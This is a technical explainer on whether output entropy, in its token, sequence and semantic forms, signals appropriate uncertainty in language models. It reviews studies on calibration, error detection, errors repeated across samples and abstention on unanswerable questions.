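# Why High Output Entropy Is a Poor Sign of Appropriate Uncertainty in Language Models

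## What appropriate uncertainty is and how it might be measured

Output entropy measures how widely a language model's possible outputs spread. It is high when the model's answers vary and low when the same answer comes back every time, and researchers and engineers often treat it as a measure of how unsure the model is. Such a measure would be useful because language models produce fabrications (invented answers presented as fact) as fluently as true answers, so someone reading a single response can't easily tell them apart. But treating entropy this way is unreliable for unanswerable questions, which permit no justified definite answer because nobody knows one, a detail is missing or a premise is false.

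One such question is what William Shakespeare ate for breakfast on his tenth birthday, about which no record survives. Suppose someone asks three models this question twenty times each. The scattered model makes up a different meal nearly every time, such as porridge, cold mutton, or bread and ale. The fixed model makes up the same meal, bread and cheese, all twenty times. The abstaining model replies every time that no record survives and that nobody can know. Entropy depends only on how much the outputs vary, so the scattered model has the highest entropy. But only the abstaining model is appropriately uncertain, because appropriateness depends on what the evidence about Shakespeare justifies.

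### From a prompt to a spread of responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a neural network with a large set of fixed numerical parameters. Given a prompt split into tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. A selection step then picks one token to add to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text, repeating the process until the response is complete (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*).

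The selection step can be greedy, always taking the most probable token, which tends to give the same response every time. It can also sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the distribution after the Shakespeare question puts 0.5 on "Bread", 0.3 on "Porridge" and 0.2 on "No". Of ten sampled responses, about five will open with "Bread", three with "Porridge" and two with "No". Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the opening affects everything after it. A response that begins with "No", for example, may well continue "record survives". The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

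*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides text generation into two steps. The prompt x and the parameters θ determine a series of token distributions, T = P(x, θ), and a decoding procedure turns those distributions into the output, y = f(T). Variation can enter at the prompt, the parameters, the token distributions or the decoding. Some of the variation in a model's responses therefore depends on settings. Temperature, for example, flattens or sharpens the distribution before each draw, and raising it makes responses more varied without changing the model's parameters.

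Entropy condenses a distribution into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, the sum runs over all outcomes, and the unit is the bit. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 has an entropy of −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If each answer has probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the model always gives the same word, the entropy is zero.

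The formula uses only the probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on which word is true. If the probabilities were swapped, so that "no" had 0.9, the entropy would still be 0.47 bits. Whoever applies the formula must also decide whether an outcome is a single token, a whole response, or a meaning that several responses share. The same model can have high entropy under one definition and low entropy under another.

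### Judging a measure of uncertainty

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model attaches 70% confidence to a hundred answers and about seventy of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found that the probabilities the models gave their answers were a poor guide to how often those answers were right.

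A score can be well calibrated and still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 60% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in finding its mistakes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two kinds of case. It is the chance that the score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. When entropy is used to detect errors, for example, the AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank the cases in the wrong order. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36 when models from four families were asked how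 confident they were in their answers, because the models reported the most confidence in plausible fabrications.

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two particular classes. A score that separates right answers from wrong ones may be useless for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a paper that reports only the AUROC for right and wrong answers doesn't show whether the score can identify unanswerable questions.

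Abstention is a response that declines to give a definite answer, by saying "I don't know", naming what is missing or asking for clarification. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues) defines it as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. A flat refusal is at one end, and partial abstentions, in which the model concedes that it cannot answer but then offers a guess, are further along. Partial abstentions are hard to count because the same text contains both an admission of ignorance and a possible fabrication.

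### Two things that "uncertain" can mean

Researchers usually classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variability or ambiguity in the subject of the question, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a question about tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data would settle. To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6 instead of 5, a mistake that more training on the point would have corrected.

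The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of model and the information it receives. For example, much of the supposedly irreducible uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature disappears if the prompt includes a good weather forecast. Uncertainty about Shakespeare's breakfast is also hard to classify. What he ate is a fixed fact, so the uncertainty looks epistemic, yet no amount of surviving text would reduce it.

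For unanswerable questions, it matters more whether someone is unsure which answer is right or sure of not being in a position to answer. A student who hesitates between two dates for a battle is unsure which is right. A historian asked about the breakfast is sure of not being in a position to answer, and may have no candidate answers in mind.

Wen and colleagues formalize this difference by defining answerability as a function a(x) of the query alone and confidence as a function c(x, y) of the query and a proposed response. A system can therefore assess answerability before it produces an answer, but it needs a proposed answer to assess confidence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes confidence in a proposed answer from confidence that one can answer. Most existing methods conflate the two. According to *Beyond "I Don't Know"*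 (2026), abstention methods do not distinguish a flaw in the question from a gap in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between suspending judgment and holding a middling degree of belief, or credence, such as 0.5 that a tossed coin landed heads. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argued that suspending is an attitude, not just the absence of belief. She imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. The other begins to think about it, has to deal with a plumber, and drops the question. Neither holds a belief, but only the first has taken a position. Raleigh, in *Suspending is Believing*, relays her separate argument that this position is not a middling credence either. A person may reasonably suspend judgment on each of many independent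 claims, and also on whether all of them are true. If suspending meant a credence of 0.5, then with ten claims the credence that all are true would have to be 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand, which is close to disbelief. del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, rejects another of her arguments, based on the infinitely many possible lengths of a table, but agrees that no precise credence amounts to suspension. Philosophers still disagree about what suspension is. Raleigh takes it to involve a belief that one cannot yet tell. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, ties it to an inquiring frame of mind. Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, replies that a person can be agnostic about a question and decline to inquire because she believes it unanswerable. Such a person is in the same position as the historian and need not waver.

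Whether or not a language model has attitudes, the distinction applies to its outputs and shows up in measurements. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small open models, of 2 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. He grouped the questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly, or faced a question with no answer. For each question he recorded the token-by-token probability of the model's answer and the entropy at the first token. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, average answer confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Confidence was therefore high for correct answers and low for both of the other groups. When Wagner trained a classifier on the two output signals to identify unanswerable questions, its AUROC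 ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 across the five models, so at its worst it was barely better than guessing. A user could take a low score as a sign of a problem, but could learn little from it about whether to look for a better answer or stop looking.

### Why entropy became a popular signal

Much of entropy's appeal is that it needs no labels, whereas calibration and AUROC require someone to know which answers are right. Anyone can compute entropy from a single response if they can read the token probabilities, or estimate it by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often each response recurs. It can therefore be used on new questions that have no answer key, which are the questions where a user most wants a warning that the answer may be wrong.

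Output entropy does help predict whether a model's answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a 52-billion-parameter model had lower average entropy on trivia questions it answered correctly than on those it answered wrongly, and that its solutions to programming problems passed more often when its entropy was lower. Mason and Anand obtained an AUROC of 0.757 for token entropy, pooled across their models. This means that if one correct and one wrong answer are picked at random, the wrong one has higher entropy about three times in four.

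A plausible explanation is that a model that firmly associates a question with an answer concentrates its probability on that answer, while a model without such an association spreads its probability over any answers that would fit. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reports that a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, although the instructions were identical. The paper uses the word confabulation only for arbitrary errors like this one, which change with the random seed.

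The same paper distinguishes from the start between errors that change with the seed and errors that do not. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it in sample after sample. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that any method that looks for disagreement among samples can miss such consistent errors. Mason and Anand found that the signal reversed for citations, with their models producing fabricated ones more confidently than real ones.

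The choice of test questions also limits the evidence. In one of the broadest comparisons available, Ou and colleagues tested 21 measures of uncertainty on trivia, school mathematics and programming, all of which have correct solutions. Such results support the claim that scattered responses are more often wrong when a question has a correct answer, but they do not show that a well-behaved model should give scattered responses when it has none.

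Researchers now use four competing measures of uncertainty. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token, usually averaged over a response. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of sampled responses, after a program groups those that mean the same thing. Stated confidence is the confidence the model expresses in its text, as a number or in words. Calibrated abstention measures whether the model acts on its uncertainty by abstaining when, and only when, its chance of being right falls below a stated threshold.

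## Entropy over tokens and word sequences

A measure built on token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes those probabilities anyway. Researchers combine them into a score in several ways, and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) describes the four measures below. In the formulas, y is a response of L tokens, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, given the prompt and the text so far, and P(y) is the probability of the whole response.

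| Measure | Formula | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | (1/L) Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log₂ pₜ(v) | One response, with the probabilities of all candidate tokens at each position |
| Sequence log-probability | log₂ P(y) = Σₜ log₂ pₜ(yₜ) | One response, with the probability of each token in it |
| Length-normalized log-probability | (1/L) log₂ P(y) | The same |
| Sequence entropy | −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y) over all possible responses, estimated as the average of −log₂ P(y) over M samples | M sampled responses, with their token probabilities |

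Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and researchers usually flip the sign so that a higher score means more uncertainty. Unlike entropy, a log-probability depends only on the probability of the token the model picked. Suppose the model writes a token that had a probability of 0.5, which is a log-probability of −1 in base 2. If one other token had the remaining probability, the entropy at that position is 1 bit. If 64 other tokens shared it equally, the entropy is 4 bits.

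Many services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position. The usual workaround, described in *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), is to rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and compute their entropy. This can only lower the entropy, since it leaves out the least likely tokens. Entropy can also be estimated without probabilities by counting repeats among sampled responses, but long responses rarely recur word for word. Ten samples that all differ give an estimate of log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, whatever the model's actual distribution.

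### Four wordings of one fact

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives each of these replies with probability 0.25:

- The capital of Australia is Canberra.
- Canberra is the capital of Australia.
- Australia's capital is Canberra.
- It is Canberra.

If a model gives the same answer in four different wordings, each with probability 0.25, its sequence entropy is −4 × (0.25 × log₂ 0.25) = 2 bits, although the answer never changes. A second model always begins "The capital of Australia is" and then continues with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth, each with probability 0.25. Its sequence entropy is also 2 bits, but three of its four possible replies are wrong.

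Mean token entropy doesn't distinguish the two models either. The first model's 2 bits all come from the opening token, which determines the wording, and the second model's 2 bits come from the name of the city. Both average 0.25 bits per token in a reply of eight tokens, counting the full stop and the end marker.

Dentan and colleagues found the same ambiguity within a single real response describing a product and its price. Token entropy was high in two places. After "$1,", the model split its probability between "699" and "499", which give contradictory prices. A few tokens later, it split its probability between "an" and "the", which made no difference to the facts. Semantic entropy is the usual remedy for differences of wording.

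### Length, format and fixed phrases

The log-probability of a sequence falls with each token, because each token multiplies the sequence's probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a hundred-token response about 0.00003. Dividing the log-probability by the length gives −0.15 bits per token for both. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this division an ad hoc solution and credits Malinin and Gales with making it popular.

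Dividing an uncertainty score by output length tends to overcorrect for length. Vashurin and colleagues measured how several scores changed with length when models of 8 to 9 billion parameters did translation, summarization and school mathematics. Uncertainty computed from the raw sequence log-probability rose with length, while mean token entropy fell. In translation, quality hardly depended on length, so both trends were misleading. In mathematics, longer solutions were correct less often, but their lower mean token entropy wrongly suggested that they were more reliable.

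Much of any long text is predictable, which lowers its mean entropy per token. According to *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), entropy is low where a model completes a common phrase, does a simple calculation or follows a standard template. Suppose a model gives four dates equal probability at one token, so the entropy there is 2 bits. If the other tokens have zero entropy, the mean is 0.5 bits in a four-token answer but 0.05 bits in a forty-token paragraph. An instruction to answer in full sentences can therefore lower the mean entropy without changing what the model has learned.

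High-entropy tokens often don't carry facts. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that they were frequently connectors such as "since", "therefore" and "thus", while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. A connector can mark a point where an argument could go in different directions, but the choice between "therefore" and "thus" is only stylistic.

Removing the effect of length does not always improve an uncertainty score, because long answers to hard problems are wrong more often. *TokUR* (2025) found that length normalization made log-probability worse at detecting faulty mathematical reasoning, and that length alone was a competitive score. However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) showed that some automatic measures of correctness, such as word overlap with a reference answer, favour short responses, so an uncertainty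 score that mostly tracks length looks better than it is when tested against them.

Vashurin and colleagues proposed fitting a straight line to the relation between uncertainty score and answer length and subtracting it, while using labelled examples to keep whatever part of the trend reflects real quality. On school mathematics with Google's Gemma 2 9B, this improved how well mean token entropy ranked the answers, from 0.29 to 0.40 on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one.

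### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests remove most of these complications, since the whole response can be one letter or number. In that case, stock phrases and long sentences cannot explain low entropy on a wrong answer.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested four models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Their answers were short, and every token had a probability above 0.999 whether the answer was right or wrong. Mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and question sets. No threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones, because entropy was almost exactly zero for both. Mudgal attributes this to small models skipping the reasoning and giving a decisive "A" or "Yes".

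The study is small, and some of its numbers are hard to reconcile. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and the 35 combinations reuse the same four small models, paired with different larger ones. In one example the model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" had a probability above 0.999, five samples would include three other letters less than once in ten million tries, so the two results cannot describe the same distribution. One model also scored 0% on a two-option test, where guessing would give about 50%, which suggests that the scoring program misread some answers. The study is therefore weak evidence that wrong answers with near-zero entropy are typical of small models, though such answers certainly occur.

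A much larger test gave more favourable results. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, most with ten options. They measured how well the entropy of the one- or two-token answer predicted errors. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics, barely better than guessing.

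| Model | Biology | Mathematics | Law | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge and is less useful for questions that require reasoning. This is plausible because a model that has not learned which organ makes a hormone may spread its probability over several options, whereas a model that makes a calculation error can put most of its probability on one wrong number.

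Their figures only partly support the account. They had a larger model label each question by whether it needed complex reasoning. Phi-4's AUROC was 0.59 on questions labeled as not needing it and 0.56 on those labeled as needing it, a far smaller gap than the one between biology and mathematics. The labels may be unreliable, since the larger model's difficulty ratings predicted errors no better than chance. Law doesn't fit the account well either, with an AUROC of 0.50 for Phi-4.

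The model mattered about as much as the subject. Token entropy worked better for Qwen 72B in mathematics than for Mistral in biology. It reached 0.70 overall for Qwen 1.5B, which is only slightly larger than the models Mudgal tested, so small size alone does not make token entropy useless.

### Models that reason at length

Many current models write out pages of reasoning before they answer, so anyone computing entropy must choose which tokens to include. *Don't Blink* (2026) distinguishes average entropy over the full response from average entropy over the final answer alone. The final answer often just repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its tokens can have very low entropy even if the reasoning went wrong.

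Token entropy averaged over a model's reasoning detects errors reasonably well. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on trivia, olympiad mathematics and two sets of advanced academic questions. Mean token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.678 for semantic entropy, which required ten sampled answers to each question. Mean token entropy is therefore almost as good for someone who wants a rough warning from a single response.

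The number of tokens did slightly better than either, at 0.686. To test whether entropy was just a proxy for length, Braun and colleagues compared only responses of similar length. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, as expected, but the AUROC of token entropy fell by only 0.015, so token entropy carries information that length does not. Length also transfers poorly between kinds of question. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length reached AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 on one set of mathematics problems, but its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on other benchmarks for all eight models.

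Entropy usually falls as a model works through a problem, but Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that falling entropy does not imply progress towards the truth. Suppose a model halfway through a problem is equally likely to end with 12 or 15, and the right answer is 12. If it then makes a mistake that leads only to 15, the entropy over final answers drops from 1 bit to zero, and the chance of being right drops from one half to zero.

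To test how often falling entropy accompanies correctness, researchers stopped sixteen models at different points in their reasoning and sampled final answers from each point. They correlated the entropy of those answers with how improbable the correct answer was. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tended to become more probable as entropy fell. On school mathematics, the correlation for Gemma 2 9B was −0.30 before instruction tuning and 0.64 afterwards. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, it was 0.80 on school problems but −0.77 on competition algebra, where the model's answers tended to narrow towards wrong ones. Training on correct solutions seems to create the link between falling entropy and correctness, but the link can fail on problems beyond the model's ability.

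Token entropy measures only how predictable the next token is, so it is less directly related to correctness than entropy over final answers. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) plotted token entropy for two Qwen models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found that it fell similarly in correct and incorrect solutions.

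The way entropy falls during a model's reasoning may be more informative than its average. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on features such as the slope of several uncertainty measures, including token entropy, over the course of the reasoning. The classifiers predicted correctness on school mathematics with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions. On a set of logic puzzles, however, the results for two of the five models were close to chance. Unlike entropy alone, the method needs answers already marked right or wrong for training.

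Results for computer programs are weaker. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, found correlations of −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22 between mean token entropy and passing tests in three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Programs with higher entropy tended to fail more often, as expected, but the correlations are too weak to identify individual faulty programs. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also reports heavy overlap between the entropies of working and failing programs.

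Whether high or low entropy signals an error can depend on the software around the model. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran Gemma 4 on questions about images, on its own and inside several programs that let it call tools. On its own and in one of these programs, OpenCode, the wrong attempts included a group of long responses with low entropy. In another, ZeroClaw, wrong attempts had higher entropy than correct ones. A rule based on the ZeroClaw runs that flags high entropy would miss the long failures in OpenCode.

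## Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy treats all responses with the same meaning as one outcome. In the Australia example, both models had a sequence entropy of 2 bits. The model with four wordings of "Canberra" has a semantic entropy of zero, while the model that names four different cities still has 2 bits.

### Grouping responses by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. A program samples responses to one question, usually ten, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

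The method puts two responses in the same group only if each entails the other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" entail each other, so they mean the same thing. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but not the reverse, since a service that launched in 1998 could have launched in May, so these two responses go in separate groups.

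To test whether two responses mean the same thing, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program first attaches the question to each response, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing. It then compares each response in turn with one representative of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Ten responses require between nine comparisons, if they all agree, and 45, if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. Checked against 300 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the classifier's judgements of equivalence were 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage.

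Semantic entropy is too low when the grouping merges different answers and too high when it splits paraphrases, as Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives an example of splitting. A Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Its answer was correct, but the two-way test put the date and the year in separate groups, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as a likely error.

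### The formula and a worked example

The probability of a group c is the total probability of all the responses s that belong to it, given the question x. Semantic entropy is the entropy over those totals:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the responses s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x), summed over the groups c

Nobody can list every response a model might give, so in practice researchers estimate the group probabilities from M samples. There are two ways to do this:

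- Probability-weighted: add the model's probabilities for the sampled responses in each group, then divide by the total for all groups so that the results sum to 1.
- Counted: divide the number of samples in each group by M.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the weighted form with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

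The counted form of semantic entropy requires only the text of the responses. Suppose a model is asked ten times which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and it answers St. Louis six times, Chicago three times and Paris once.

| Group | Samples | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

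The semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed in meaning and 3.32 bits if all ten differed.

### Early results and the intended target

The 2023 tests used OPT, a family of open models from Meta. With the largest one tested, which has 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on the questions about passages. Ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model got a trivia question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia, so most of the signal came from the number of different meanings.

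Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal brought the method to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2024. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across six models and five sets of questions, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. They also introduced the counted form, because GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, and found that it worked about as well as the weighted form. To handle whole paragraphs, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the model's new answers varied.

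The *Nature* paper targets only arbitrary errors, the kind that change with the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues list three kinds of error that fall outside this target:

- consistent errors that a model learned from faulty training data, such as common misconceptions
- falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalization

They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality" for this reason. Their question sets also have a gap, because the version they used of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, does not include the unanswerable questions its makers added later.

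The tests could not isolate arbitrary errors, so the AUROC of 0.790 covers wrong answers of every kind. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, its intended target. They also infer that arbitrary errors are common, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could in principle detect the other kinds too. That inference is shaky because the classifier learned from only 400 examples per question set and may have done badly for reasons unrelated to the mix of errors.

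### Errors repeated in every sample

If all ten responses fall into one group, that group has a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero because log₂ 1 = 0. This holds whether the shared answer is right, wrong, or "I don't know".

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) estimates how often this hides an error. The researchers sampled ten responses per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD. For about 12% of the questions the model got wrong, all ten responses were identical. Including errors repeated in different words would raise that figure.

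A user wants to know how often a unanimous answer is wrong, which depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model is unanimous whenever it is right, and also gives the same wrong answer in every sample for 12% of the questions it gets wrong. If it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, about one of its 91 unanimous answers is wrong. If it answers only 30 correctly, about 8 of its 38 unanimous answers are wrong.

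In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on TriviaQA and a set of factual questions in Chinese. Among the questions whose responses all fell into one group, between 14% and 44% of the answers were wrong. Semantic entropy could not rank these questions because each had a score of zero. Its AUROC was therefore exactly 50%, since a tie counts as half a success.

Ma and colleagues propose a replacement score, Semantic Energy, that uses logits, the raw numbers a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 3 for two candidate tokens give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 15 and 13. Earlier work found that logits tend to be higher on inputs that resemble the training data, so their overall level, which the conversion discards, may indicate how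 familiar a question is. Semantic Energy averages the negative logits of the chosen tokens in each response, adds up these averages within a group and divides by the number of samples. A lower value means less uncertainty.

| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese factual | 44% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
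| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 50.0% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese factual | 23% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 50.0% | 65.8% |

With an AUROC of 59% to 67%, the score is better than guessing but would still rate many repeated errors as safer than correct answers. Its theoretical basis is also not rigorous. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not make logits behave like an energy, and that any resemblance is a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize the network.

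Li and colleagues tried to make the model's errors vary instead. They fine-tuned three models on several wordings of each correct answer, hoping that a model trained to vary its wording would also stop repeating the same wrong answers. With the best version of the training for each question set, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.778 to 0.816 on TriviaQA and from 0.705 to 0.759 on SQuAD. But some of the benefit comes from fine-tuning of any kind. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and the best version with varied wordings raised it to 0.839.

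Larger models may not remove the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples were at least as frequent in larger models, and that all four types of error detector it tested had clear weaknesses in detecting them.

### Repeated errors and persistent errors

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense from the earlier *Nature* paper. It reserves the word for a wrong answer that cannot be corrected by rephrasing the question or by changing the instructions or sampling settings. If any of these changes does produce the right answer, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. Of the wrong answers given by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 36% were confabulations and 62% were semantic illusions. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty.

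On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. These similar rates don't show that the detectors catch repeated errors as well as others, because an error can be persistent in this sense without being repeated. If a model names a different wrong year in every sample and never the right one, the error is persistent, but the semantic entropy is high. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed the models to answer "I don't know", persistent errors fell to 4% of the total, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. Results varied widely between detectors, only some of which compare samples.

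The detectors gave their highest scores to questions that the model never answered correctly but on which it expressed uncertainty under at least one condition. On such questions, the model can guess in some responses and admit uncertainty in others, which differs from saying "I don't know" every time.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA's 817 questions test for common misconceptions, which models are especially likely to repeat in every sample. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well several scores separated right from wrong answers to these questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. Token entropy did worse, at 0.51 to 0.52.

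Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, reached 0.80 to 0.94 for the same four models. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions and judged answers that the researchers supplied instead of the model's own. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, with an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. Two of the four models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019. Even so, the low score for semantic entropy would be expected from its inventors' list of exclusions.

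### The objection that the method only clusters

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty measures for language models share this weakness because they are just unsupervised clustering, which sorts unlabelled items by similarity. Semantic entropy is their plainest example. The entailment model determines which answers are grouped together, the entropy measures how concentrated the groups are, and no step checks an answer against the world. A low score therefore shows that the model gives consistent answers, which may still be false.

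They extend the argument to methods that build a network of similar responses, and to P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The argument is weaker for P(True) because it rests on a plot in which the model's internal states form separate clusters for high and low P(True). The model computes P(True) from those states, so some separation is unsurprising.

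Their practical complaints are stronger. They took the 10% of questions that each measure rated most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B and compared the lists. Based on the overlaps they report, semantic entropy shared about 24% of its list with the network method and about 15% with P(True). Random lists would share 10%. Each measure could still find more errors than chance, but users who chose different measures would get warnings about mostly different questions.

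Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, all samples agree and semantic entropy can no longer rank answers, although the model's knowledge has not changed. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference, so the method seems to work across a range of ordinary settings.

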